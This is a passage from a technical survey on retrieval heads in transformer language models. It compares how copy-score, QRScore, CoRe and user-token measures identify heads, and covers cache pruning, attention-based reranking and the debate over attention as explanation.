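The 490 heads in this category aren't necessarily retrieval heads, because the category is very broad. In the middle of a 2,048-token excerpt, more than 90% of the available tokens are at least 65 positions back, so a head can qualify by spreading a quarter of its attention thinly over hundreds of words. Across all heads, distant content received 18.4% of non-sink attention, while tokens in the nearest 64 positions received about half.

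A stricter test in the same project measured which heads' attention helps to predict the next word. It took an earlier occurrence of the current word that a head attended to, and predicted that the word that came next there would come next again. Of the 16 heads chosen for this on one half of the novels, 13 were also chosen on the other half, all in layers 15 to 22. Adding their predictions to a forecaster based on word counts raised its agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. The best method of choosing the earlier occurrence without using attention added just under 1 point. The paper identifies these 13 heads with Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads, but none of them were ablated, so the identification rests on similar behaviour.

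### How the count depends on the test

The same kind of model can have a handful of retrieval heads or several hundred, depending on the definition.

| What counts | Source and models | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score above 0.5 | Wu and colleagues, four families | 0.1–0.8% |
| Copies the needle at a given token | Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% |
| Predicts the next word best on both halves of the novels | Census of Mistral-7B | 1.3% |
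| Copy score above 0.1 | Wu and colleagues, four families | 3–6% |
| Most attended token is in the needle in over 10% of tests | Bayram, four models | 4–9% |
| Copies the needle at least once | Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 23% |
| Copy score above zero | Wu and colleagues, four families | 27–55% |
| Distant content is the largest operation | Census of Mistral-7B | 48% |

Changing the threshold alone moves Wu and colleagues' share of heads counted as retrieval heads from under 1% to as much as 55%. The threshold of 0.1 is a convention, and the scores have no natural gap there. The time window matters almost as much. Changing it moves the count in Llama-3.1-8B from 13 to 238 heads.

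Models also differ in how sharply their heads divide into those that retrieve and those that don't. Bayram found that 86% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly zero, whereas most heads in OLMo-2-7B showed some retrieval signal. Saying that 5% of heads retrieve therefore describes Qwen2.5-7B better than OLMo-2-7B.

The number of heads that retrieve also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues expected retrieval to be less concentrated in tasks that draw on a model's own knowledge and reasoning, and they cited earlier work that found only about 50% sparsity in general chat. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Elastic Attention*. They ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Wu and colleagues' method and restricted more and more of them to part of the text. Summarisation hardly got worse, but question answering declined sharply once the share of restricted heads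 passed a certain point. They suggest that a summary needs only a general impression of the text, while an answer can depend on a single detail.

All the copying measures also fail to count cases where a head finds the right passage but the answer uses different words. Detectors based on relevance or logit contribution can pick up such heads, so the low counts partly reflect the copy score's narrow definition of retrieval.

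### Do heads specialise during training?

Most heads rarely or never copy from distant text, even under a generous definition of retrieval. One explanation is that a few heads come to specialise in this copying during training. Copy scores stay stable between base models and the models derived from them, which shows that the specialisation comes from pretraining but doesn't explain how it arises.

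Bayram ran his detector on 45 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo-2-7B, taken between 84 billion and 3,859 billion training tokens. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose roughly 3.5-fold and settled between 300 and 449, apart from one brief dip to 112.

This is good evidence that training shapes retrieval heads, but not that it concentrates retrieval in ever fewer of them, because their number increased. The checkpoints also don't show the heads first appearing, since about 100 were already there early in the series.

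Bayram reports 87 retrieval heads for the finished OLMo-2-7B, far below the 300 to 449 in the late checkpoints. He notes that the count depends on context length and threshold, but it stayed between 81 and 95 when he varied them in his other runs. The checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so a later stage might have lowered the number. Until someone explains the difference and repeats the analysis on a second training run, the late jump is a weak basis for any theory.

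### Does positional encoding limit the number?

Retrieval over thousands of tokens might be hard for most heads because of how models encode word order. The models discussed here use rotary position embedding, which turns each pair of dimensions in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $i$ turns by

$$\theta^{-2i/d_k}$$

radians per token, where $\theta$ is a constant called the base and $d_k$ is the vector length, as before. In Mistral-7B, with a base of 1,000,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every five million.

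The score between a query and a key depends on the difference between their angles. A fast pair helps tell neighbouring tokens apart, but over thousands of tokens it turns too many times to give a steady signal. Developers raise the base to make the slow pairs even slower, which helps with long texts. Bayram asked whether a higher base prevents retrieval heads from forming.

| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of heads |
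|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

There is no sign that it does, but the models also differ in training data and architecture, which could hide a small effect.

Positional encoding affects which dimensions a retrieval head relies on. Bayram zeroed the slowest-rotating dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B. Zeroing 16 of the 128 dimensions lowered needle accuracy from 1.00 to 0.885, and zeroing 32 lowered it to 0.175, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 0.98. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions of other heads in the same layers did not reduce accuracy. The Mistral-7B project found a matching pattern in a single 8,000-token document, where the slowest 15 of 64 dimension pairs contributed 59% of the score between a query and a distant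 key, compared with the 23% expected if all pairs contributed equally.

The same kind of experiment shows how much spare capacity there is. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram damaged the slow dimensions in a growing share of the 101 heads he had detected. At 30% of the heads, accuracy was only 0.045 lower than when he damaged the fast dimensions instead. The gap grew to 0.585 at 50% and 0.975 at 100%. A model can evidently lose a good part of its strongest retrieval heads with little effect on its accuracy in a simple needle test.

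Every head in a layer has the same set of fast and slow pairs, so these pairs don't explain why one head retrieves and its neighbour doesn't. Positional encoding determines what a head needs to match distant text, but the difference between heads must lie in their learned weights.

### Local text and idle heads

Another possibility is that most predictions don't need distant text. If the next word usually follows from the current sentence, training puts little pressure on the model to develop many heads that look further back. The census fits this idea, since about half of non-sink attention stayed within 64 tokens and the predictions from the best distant readers applied at only 10% to 20% of positions. But these measurements come from a trained model reading novels, so they don't show what caused it to develop that way. A proper test, which none of the studies here ran, would train otherwise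 identical models on texts that require different amounts of distant information and count the retrieval heads in each.

A different kind of explanation is that attention sinks let a head specialise in something that rarely comes up, because the head can put its attention on a sink the rest of the time. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that 60% of all attention went to sinks, defined broadly to include newlines and the first 64 positions of each excerpt. It counted a head as idle at a position when at least 90% of the head's attention was on sinks. The median head was idle at 3.8% of positions, and a quarter of heads were idle at more than 22.6%.

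An intervention supports the idea that sinks protect the model from useless output. Taking the attention a head gave to sinks and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens made predictions worse than switching the head off. This held at both layers for which the paper reports the comparison. Sinks can therefore explain why a head copies at one token and not at the next, but they don't explain why so few heads copy at all, because a model in which every head retrieved occasionally would need sinks just as much.

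Of these explanations, the most directly supported is that pretraining gives heads different, lasting roles. So far, we can only infer why just a minority of them retrieve.

### Can a model manage with only a few full-length heads?

While it generates text, a model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a computer's memory. If only a few heads need distant text, the others can discard their old entries. Wu and colleagues suggested saving memory this way, and systems that do so are a practical test of how few heads are enough.

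In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built RTPurbo, a system that keeps the full cache for about 15% of heads, or 210 of 1,536 in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. To choose these heads, they placed the same needle at the start and end of one long document and measured how much attention each head gave from the second copy to the first. The other heads see only the first four tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and the most recent 8,192.

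The table compares it with full attention and with RazorAttention, an earlier method that Zhou and colleagues ran with the same 15% of heads. LongBench is a collection of tasks on long texts, and RULER is a set of synthetic tests, including several kinds of needle test.

| Method | LongBench | RULER, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.80 | 89.65 | 86.23 |
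| RTPurbo | 54.24 | 90.0 | 85.49 |
| RazorAttention | 52.98 | 88.69 | 85.11 |

RTPurbo stays within a point of full attention overall, but Zhou and colleagues first trained the model for several hundred steps to work under the restriction. Its scores therefore show that a model can adapt to having only 15% of its heads attend to the whole text, but not how many heads the original model used. RazorAttention involves no training, so its scores are better evidence of that number. It loses about a point on average, but its score on MuSiQue falls from 38.30 to 29.15. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine facts from different places, and RTPurbo's score on them also drops, to 35.29.

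The restricted heads aren't local in the census's sense either, because their window of 8,192 tokens is 128 times as long as the 64 tokens the census treated as nearby. That window covers many documents completely. RULER at 64,000 tokens is the more demanding test, because the window covers only an eighth of the text.

Accuracy can drop sharply when fewer than 15% of heads keep the full cache. When Zhou and colleagues kept it for only 10%, accuracy on a mathematics exam fell from 88.2% to 79.3%, while accuracy on a needle test with several competing needles fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. Raising the share from 15% to 30% brought almost no improvement. The mathematics score fell most, even though the questions are short, because the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and without enough heads with a full cache it loses access to the beginning of the text. This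 agrees with Wu and colleagues' results on chain-of-thought reasoning.

Even the selected heads work very differently. In a text of 64,000 tokens, one head in layer 43 put 90% of its attention on 21 tokens, while a head in layer 24 spread the same share over 24,621. The first behaves like a head that copies a needle, but the second attends to more than a third of the text at once and might have a copy score of zero.

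Tang and colleagues compared several other systems that keep full attention in more heads, about 30%, and restrict the rest. One of them, DuoAttention, lost little on most tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, it scored 29.93 on summarisation, compared with 30.26 for the unrestricted model. But on questions about several documents it scored 45.21, compared with 51.85, and the loss was similar with Qwen3-8B.

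These systems keep so many heads partly because, in most current models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a system has to keep the whole set if any head in it retrieves. Bayram found that in Llama-3.1-8B, where four heads share each set, the sets with any retrieval heads had 1.5 on average. His 47 retrieval heads would therefore occupy about 31 of the model's 256 sets, and preserving them all would require keeping 12% of the cache instead of 4.6%.

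That still leaves a large gap between 12% and 30%, and even 30% wasn't enough for questions about several documents. Tang and colleagues' own system chooses the restricted heads separately for each input. It scored 48.92 on these questions when those heads could attend only to the start of the text and the most recent tokens. Letting them also attend to selected blocks of distant text raised the score to 52.94, slightly above the unrestricted model's, but lowered performance on synthetic tasks. So some of the distant information useful for multi-document questions seems to pass through heads outside the group these systems single out for retrieval.

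## Do different measures pick the same heads?

When a system keeps a full cache for only some heads, the choice of heads depends on the test used to identify them. The copy score misses retrieval when the answer paraphrases the passage, so other detectors drop the copying requirement. Like the user-token rule, they add up attention mass, but only on passages labelled as relevant.

### Scoring heads by attention to relevant passages

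Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, introduced the query-focused retrieval score, or QRScore. The prompt contains a set of documents followed by a question. A head's score is the attention mass it places on the relevant documents, averaged over the question's tokens:

$$\text{QRScore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \; \sum_{d \in D^*} \; \sum_{j \in d} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

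Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of relevant documents, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from question token $t$ to document token $j$. If a question has five tokens, and the head's total attention from each to the relevant document is 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its QRScore is the mean, 0.40.

Zhang and colleagues averaged this score over a small seed set. For tasks with long inputs, they used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, and left these questions out of the evaluation. For document search, they used 128 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. They kept the 16 highest-scoring heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and the top 32 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is 1% to 2% of all heads. The seed examples need labels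 showing which documents are relevant, but they don't need answers.

Apart from the labels, QRScore differs from the user-token rule in measuring attention from every token of the question, rather than only from the last position of the input. It also ranks all the model's heads together, so one layer can supply several heads and another none.

A small seed set seems to be enough to pick the heads. When Zhang and colleagues drew three separate samples of 128 NQ questions, any two of the resulting top-64 lists for Llama-3.1-8B shared 51 to 53 heads.

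### Penalising attention to distractors

A head with a high QRScore may give more attention to an irrelevant document than to the relevant one. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.60 to a distractor, while another gives 0.25 and 0.02. The first head has the higher QRScore, but ranking the documents by its attention would put the distractor first.

To avoid this, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compared the relevant document with its competitors. Their CoRe score (short for contrastive retrieval) is a softmax over documents:

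$$\text{CoRe}_h = \frac{\exp\left(s_h(d^+)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(s_h(d^+)/\tau\right) + \sum_{d^- \in D^-} \exp\left(s_h(d^-)/\tau\right)}$$

The mass $s_h(d)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to document $d$, again averaged over the question's tokens. The relevant document is $d^+$, the set of irrelevant ones is $D^-$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a difference in mass affects the score. With $\tau = 0.1$, the head with masses of 0.30 on the relevant document and 0.60 on the irrelevant one scores 0.05, and the head with 0.25 and 0.02 scores 0.91.

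Tran and colleagues averaged the score over 1,000 NQ questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 hard negatives (irrelevant passages that a search model ranked highly for the same question). They kept only the eight highest-scoring heads in each model.

At a low temperature, a head can score well by giving the relevant passage only slightly more attention than the others, but at a high temperature it must also give that passage a substantial share of its attention. For example, a head might put nearly all its attention on the sink, 0.05 on the relevant passage and none on the other 49. At a temperature of 0.1, which Tran and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, this head scores 0.03, barely above the 0.02 of a head with no preference. At 0.001, their setting for Mistral-7B, it scores almost exactly 1. In their tests, however, the location of the best heads and the quality of the results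 stayed stable over a broad range of temperatures.

### Different choices from the same heads

In the earlier four-head example, the user-token rule chose head D, which attended mostly to irrelevant text, over head C, which attended mostly to the needle. The table shows the other measures for C, D and an invented fifth head, E, which has the rest of its attention on the first token. The values are calculated with the other context as a single distractor and a temperature of 0.1, on the assumption that the question's tokens attend to the needle and to the other context as much as the last position does.

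| Head | Needle | Other context | All user tokens | Copy credit for this token | QRScore | CoRe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.65 | Possible | 0.55 | 0.993 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.85 | None | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Possible | 0.60 | 0.982 |

The user-token rule picks D, QRScore picks E, and CoRe picks C. D can't get copy credit because its weight on the first token, 0.10, is larger than its total weight on the needle's tokens. C and E could get copy credit, depending on how their weight is spread within the needle.

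The label-based measures all rate D poorly and differ only on two heads, both of which attend mostly to the needle. The user-token rule can make a much larger error.

### How much the lists overlap

Tran and colleagues published separate lists of the top eight heads by copy score, QRScore and CoRe score for two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the CoRe list shares no heads with the copy-score list and three with the QRScore list. In Mistral-7B, the CoRe list shares two heads with each of the others. The copy-score and QRScore lists share one head in each model. Only one head, head 0 in layer 18 of Mistral-7B, is on all three lists for its model.

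These differences are too large to come from sampling noise. When Tran and colleagues repeated the CoRe selection for Llama-3.1-8B with a fresh sample of 1,000 questions, an average of 7.3 of the eight heads stayed the same. They also selected heads using examples from biomedical, scientific, financial and fact-checking datasets, and each of the resulting lists shared at least six heads with the others.

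The overlaps look very different further down the rankings.

| CoRe heads compared with | Model | Top 8 | Top 32 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-score heads | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Copy-score heads | Mistral-7B | 2 | 19 | 35 |
| QR heads | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| QR heads | Mistral-7B | 2 | 25 | 48 |

Each model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 32 would share one head on average, and two random lists of 64 would share four. The measures therefore pick largely the same few dozen heads but rank them differently. QRScore and CoRe will give similar lists to someone who keeps 64 heads to save memory, but may give almost entirely different ones to someone who studies a handful in detail.

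The examples used for selection matter too. Zhang and colleagues found only eight heads in common between the top 32 QR heads and the top 32 copy-score heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Using the same model but different prompts and seed questions, Tran and colleagues found that CoRe's top 32 shared 27 heads with the QR list and 16 with the copy-score list. Their QR and copy-score lists must therefore have at least 11 heads in common.

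The highest-ranked CoRe heads also tend to be in earlier layers. Tran and colleagues could remove the last half of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with almost no effect on how well the CoRe heads ranked documents. With QR heads or copy-score heads, they could remove only 30% to 40% of the layers before the ranking got worse.

### Document reranking as a common test

Different lists don't show which measure is better, so these studies compare the heads on a practical task, reranking search results. A search engine first returns a few dozen or a few hundred candidate documents, which a reranker then puts in a better order. To rerank with attention, the software puts all the candidates in one prompt, followed by the question, and adds up the attention mass that the selected heads give each candidate. It repeats this with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracts the result, to remove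 attention that a document would get regardless of the question. It ranks the candidates by the remaining mass, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

The usual metric is nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten, more for higher positions, and equals 100 for a perfect order. Zhang and colleagues used different sets of heads to rerank shuffled candidates from BEIR, a collection of search datasets on subjects from finance to medicine. On LongMemEval, they also measured recall, the share of the relevant passages that the heads placed near the top.

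| Heads used | BEIR, Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR, Qwen2.5-7B | LongMemEval, Llama-3.1-8B | LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 19.9 | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 22.6 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copy-score heads | 43.4 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 QR heads | 47.5 | 31.9 | 85.6 | 83.2 |

QRScore used realistic questions while the copy score used needle tests, so the gain could have come from the data rather than the measure. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues also computed QRScore on needle tests. For Llama-3.1-8B this gave 46.8 on BEIR, so the change of measure accounts for 3.4 of the 4.1 points gained and the realistic questions for the other 0.7. On LongMemEval, the measure and the data contributed about equally.

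Tran and colleagues then compared eight QR heads with eight CoRe heads, selecting both sets on the same data. The BEIR scores here aren't comparable with those above because this test used 15 datasets instead of 11 and reranked 40 candidates per question instead of 200. A dense retriever, which compares numerical summaries of the question and each document, supplied the candidates, and its own ranking scored 49.1.

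| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Granite-3.2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 50.2 | 47.9 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| 8 copy-score heads | 50.0 | – | – | – |
| 8 QR heads | 51.3 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| 8 CoRe heads | 52.1 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 51.0 |

CoRe has the highest average for every model, but in Llama-3.1-8B it leads QRScore by less than a point. The difference is largest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar ones. Llama scored 82.3 there with CoRe heads and 74.6 with QR heads, as one would expect if QRScore selects some heads that respond to anything similar to the question. Both sets of heads made the ranking worse than the retriever's original order, which scored 86.7.

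How a measure penalises distractors matters a good deal. Tran and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the difference between their masses on relevant and irrelevant passages, which scored 48.6 in Mistral-7B, slightly below plain QRScore. Ranking by the ratio of the two masses did well in Mistral-7B, at 50.6, but scored only 18.0 in Qwen3-4B, because a head with almost no mass on the distractors can have a very large ratio even if it has little mass on the relevant passage.

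Reranking favours QRScore and CoRe over the copy score because it uses the same quantity they use to select heads, attention from the question to each document. Ablation provides a more independent comparison. Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and ran needle tests. Masking the QR heads made the model fail almost completely, while masking the copy-score heads did much less damage, even though the copy score was designed around needle tests.

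A model can also rank passages well and still answer badly. On CLIPPER, a test of claims about books, the QR heads of Llama-3.2-3B placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters among the top five, close to the 98.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. When each model judged the claims using its own top five chapters, the small model was right 24.4% of the time and the large one 74.1%.

### Rerankers that train the selected heads

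The studies so far did not change the models' weights. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) selected the top 16 QR heads of Qwen3-4B, then fine-tuned the model so that these heads would rank relevant passages higher. The table shows recall among the top three passages. MuSiQue and HotpotQA use Wikipedia, NarrativeQA and DetectiveQA use long stories, and LoCoMo uses long-running conversations.

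| Dataset | QR heads before training | QR heads after training |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 63.12 | 70.19 |
| HotpotQA | 90.20 | 95.05 |
| NarrativeQA | 24.28 | 29.11 |
| DetectiveQA | 23.71 | 32.22 |
| LoCoMo | 85.93 | 87.34 |

The untrained heads averaged 50.33 across the first four datasets, slightly below the 51.61 of a conventional reranker of the same size that Li and colleagues trained on the same data.

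After training, the exact choice of heads hardly mattered. Li and colleagues repeated the training with 16 heads from layers 17 to 24, few of which were among the original QR heads. Recall on NarrativeQA was 28.15, compared with 28.87 for the original heads in the same experiment. Heads from layers 10 to 17 reached only 24.51. Training can evidently teach many middle and later heads to rank passages, so a high score from a trained reranker is weak evidence of which heads retrieved information before training.

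*RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) measures attention from the tokens of model-written reasoning instead of those of the question, because a short question often leaves out the facts that connect it to the evidence. One model reads the question and candidates and writes the reasoning. The system then measures attention in a second model, which reads the question, candidates and reasoning together.

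The choice of measure changes which heads rank highest. Yan and colleagues kept only two heads per model, chosen on 800 labelled examples. In Qwen3-4B these were head 10 in layer 23 and head 8 in layer 21. When they measured attention from the question, head 10 in layer 23 stayed in the top two, but head 11 in layer 15 replaced head 8 in layer 21.

Reading attention from the reasoning instead of the question raised the average nDCG@10 over nine benchmarks from 76.12 to 77.52 before any training, and from 80.33 to 82.23 when both versions were trained in the same way. The full system beat the reranker by Li and colleagues by 3.11 points. About 1.2 of those points remain when attention is read from the question, so they must come from other differences, such as the training data. Writing the reasoning also takes time. With 4-billion-parameter models, the full system took 0.81 seconds per query,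 compared with 0.28 for their reranker.

### Attention mass in very long contexts

QRScore averages raw attention masses, which depend heavily on how much text is in the prompt. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They used BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model they trained to find a document among many in its prompt and write that document's four-digit code. They tracked six heads in layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal, using MS MARCO search queries.

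| Documents in the prompt | Log-sum-exp gap | Mass on the correct document | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.59 | 0.82 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 4.06 | 0.018 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 6.34 | 0.0018 | 0.2% |

The gap in the table comes from rewriting the softmax. If $s_j$ is the scaled query-key product for token $j$, the log-sum-exp of a set of tokens $S$ is

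$$L_S = \log \sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)$$

It is a single number for how strongly the whole set competes for attention. If $G$ is the correct document and $R$ is everything else, the mass on the correct document depends only on the difference between the two:

$$m_G = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(L_R - L_G)}$$

A gap of −1.59 gives a mass of about 0.83, and a gap of 6.34 gives about 0.0018. Both are close to the measured values.

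The formula also shows how much of the loss comes from the number of documents alone. If there were twenty times as many distractors, each competing as strongly as before, $L_R$ would rise by $\log 20$, or 3.00. The gap would rise from −1.59 to 1.41, and the mass on the correct document would fall to about 0.20. The actual mass was about a hundred times lower, so the remaining 4.9 points of the gap's increase must come from a weaker match between the query and the correct document, relative to the other documents.

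The paper's main text describes the competition from irrelevant documents as growing. But in its appendix, the log-sum-exp of their scores fell by 2.57 between 500 and 10,000 documents, even though there were more of them. The highest score of any token in the correct document fell by 11.45. So the irrelevant documents and the correct one both matched the query less well, and the decline was larger for the correct one.

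The design of BlockSearch suggests that this loss arises from a change in the query vector. Each document attends only to itself and has its own position numbering, so its keys stay almost the same however many other documents are in the prompt. The different codes in each collection change the keys slightly, but Gollapudi and colleagues found that the effect was negligible. The query vector must therefore have changed, since earlier layers build it by reading from the whole collection. The model was trained with only 256 documents at a time, so much of the change may be due to poor generalization to far larger collections.

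These figures come from six heads in one small, specially trained model, and other models may lose mass at a different rate. Gollapudi and colleagues saw the same general pattern in a second small model.

As the number of documents grows, the ranking of documents by attention degrades more slowly than the share of attention on the correct document, at least at first. At 5,000 documents, the six heads gave the correct document less than 2% of their attention, but at least one head in layer 19 still ranked it first for 33% of queries. At 10,000 documents, this fell to 8%.

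Mass still matters for the output. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a version of the model that multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. At 10,000 documents, its mass was 0.0195 and it gave the correct code for roughly 17% of queries. The original model had almost the same mass and a similar success rate at 5,000 documents.

So masses from prompts of different lengths shouldn't be averaged together to choose heads. In BlockSearch, one prompt with 500 documents would count as much as about 450 prompts with 10,000. CoRe's softmax over documents doesn't solve this, because it also starts from raw masses. At a temperature of 0.1, a head with a mass of 0.0018 on the correct document gets almost the same score as a head with no preference.

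The ranking of heads seems to carry over between prompt lengths better than the masses do. Zhang and colleagues selected QR heads in Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of 32,000 tokens and used them on prompts of 128,000. Recall on LongMemEval was 85.2, compared with 85.6 for heads selected at the full length. The difference was larger on two search datasets, 63.9 compared with 67.2.

The user-token rule compares heads within a single prompt, so length affects all the candidates together. But a head's total attention to user tokens can stay the same even when it stops retrieving the correct document, because its attention may have moved to 9,999 others in the same user turn. A fixed cut-off, such as the 0.6 that Wang and colleagues apply to their data score, would still count the response as dependent on the context.

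### How close could the user-token rule come?

The comparisons by Zhang et al. and Tran et al. cover copy-score, QR and CoRe heads but not the user-token rule. The rerankers by Li et al. and Yan et al. don't use the rule either, so these studies don't show how often it would select the same heads as the other measures.

The rule keeps one head per layer, so if a published list has four heads in the same layer, the rule can match only one of them. The largest possible overlap with each list of eight is therefore the number of layers that list covers.

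| Top eight heads by | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score | 6 | 4 |
| QRScore | 5 | 5 |
| CoRe score | 3 | 5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the top eight CoRe heads are in layers 13 and 14, so the rule, which picks one head per layer, must miss at least five of the eight. It would reach these limits only if a listed head had the largest total in every layer that contains listed heads. Picking one head at random in each layer would match 0.25 heads on average from any of the lists.

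The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of head. Wang and colleagues compute their data score in layer 15. In Mistral-7B, that layer has three of the top eight CoRe heads and one of the top eight QR heads, so several good candidates are available to the rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 has none of the top eight CoRe or QR heads and only one of the top eight copy-score heads.

A direct comparison would be simple to run, because the 1,000 NQ prompts that Tran and colleagues used have labels for the relevant passage. A researcher could apply the user-token rule to each prompt and check how much of the winning head's attention goes to that passage. Attention would be worth measuring from both the last position and the question's tokens, since Yan and colleagues' results show that changing where attention is measured from can change which heads are selected, even when the labels stay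 the same.

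## Does the head that attends most supply the answer?

The user-token rule, QRScore and CoRe all rank heads by where they attend, and the copy score adds only a check that the attended token matches the output. Calling the top-ranked heads retrieval heads assumes that a head that attends strongly to the context contributes the information the model takes from it. This assumption fails if the head's output doesn't affect the answer. It also fails, less obviously, if the head picks up a fact from the context that was already stored in the model's weights.

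### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated a similar inference in 2019, mostly in models that were much smaller and weren't transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the results, which the model uses to make a prediction. Papers often showed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

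Attention weights usually did not match how much each word affected the output, and changing them usually made little difference to it. On film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation between the attention weights and the output's sensitivity to each word was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. In one negative review, the word "waste" appeared responsible for the prediction on the heat map, but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

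The correlation was much higher, about 0.65, in a simpler model that processes each word separately. The suspected reason was that the BiLSTM's state at each word already contained information from other words. The same problem arises in a transformer, where earlier heads have added information to each position. One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence and changing the attention did change the positive predictions.

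Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced those weights. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of that many tokens can lead to the same prediction. They argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and that the existence of others doesn't make it false.

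Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the datasets were poor tests. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score on AG News, a set of news articles, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so we can't conclude anything about attention from the small effect of shuffling the weights there. On other datasets the weights were informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the BiLSTM's weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On IMDb this model scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights.

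Their last experiment gave each side some support. They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words, and succeeded on all four datasets they tried. But the simple model did poorly with the new weights on three of the four, and its IMDb score fell to 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, which describes how the model actually made its prediction.

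Saying that a head supplies the answer is a claim about how the model works, so it needs a faithful explanation. Neither side's results justify reading such an explanation directly from attention weights. *Order in the Court* (2021), in its review of the dispute, mentions one later improvement, which was to account for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. For retrieval heads, size isn't enough either, because a large vector may point in a direction unrelated to the answer.

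### Scoring a head by what it writes

Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), measures both size and direction. It requires a needle test with a known answer and has three steps.

The first step calculates how much each position in the input contributes, through a given head, to the score of the correct next token $y$:

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{t,j}$, $W_O$ and $v_j$ are the head's attention weight, output matrix and value vector, as before, and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$. The product is large only if the head attends to position $j$ and the vector it writes from there points towards $u_y$.

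This calculation underlies the earlier "Eiffel Tower" example, where a head with a weight of 0.30 added almost nothing to the score of "Yuki" and a head with a weight of 0.08 added 1.3. The second head contributes about 16 per unit of attention. If the first head had written towards "Yuki" as strongly, its weight of 0.30 would have added 4.9. Gema and colleagues reuse the 0.08 and 1.3 in a longer worked example, where they call the numbers illustrative. The example therefore explains how attention could mislead, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

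The second step compares the needle with the rest of the input. If $G$ is the set of needle positions and $N$ is the total number of positions, the contrast is

$$\sum_{j \in G} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{|G|}{N - |G|} \sum_{j \notin G} \phi_{t,j}$$

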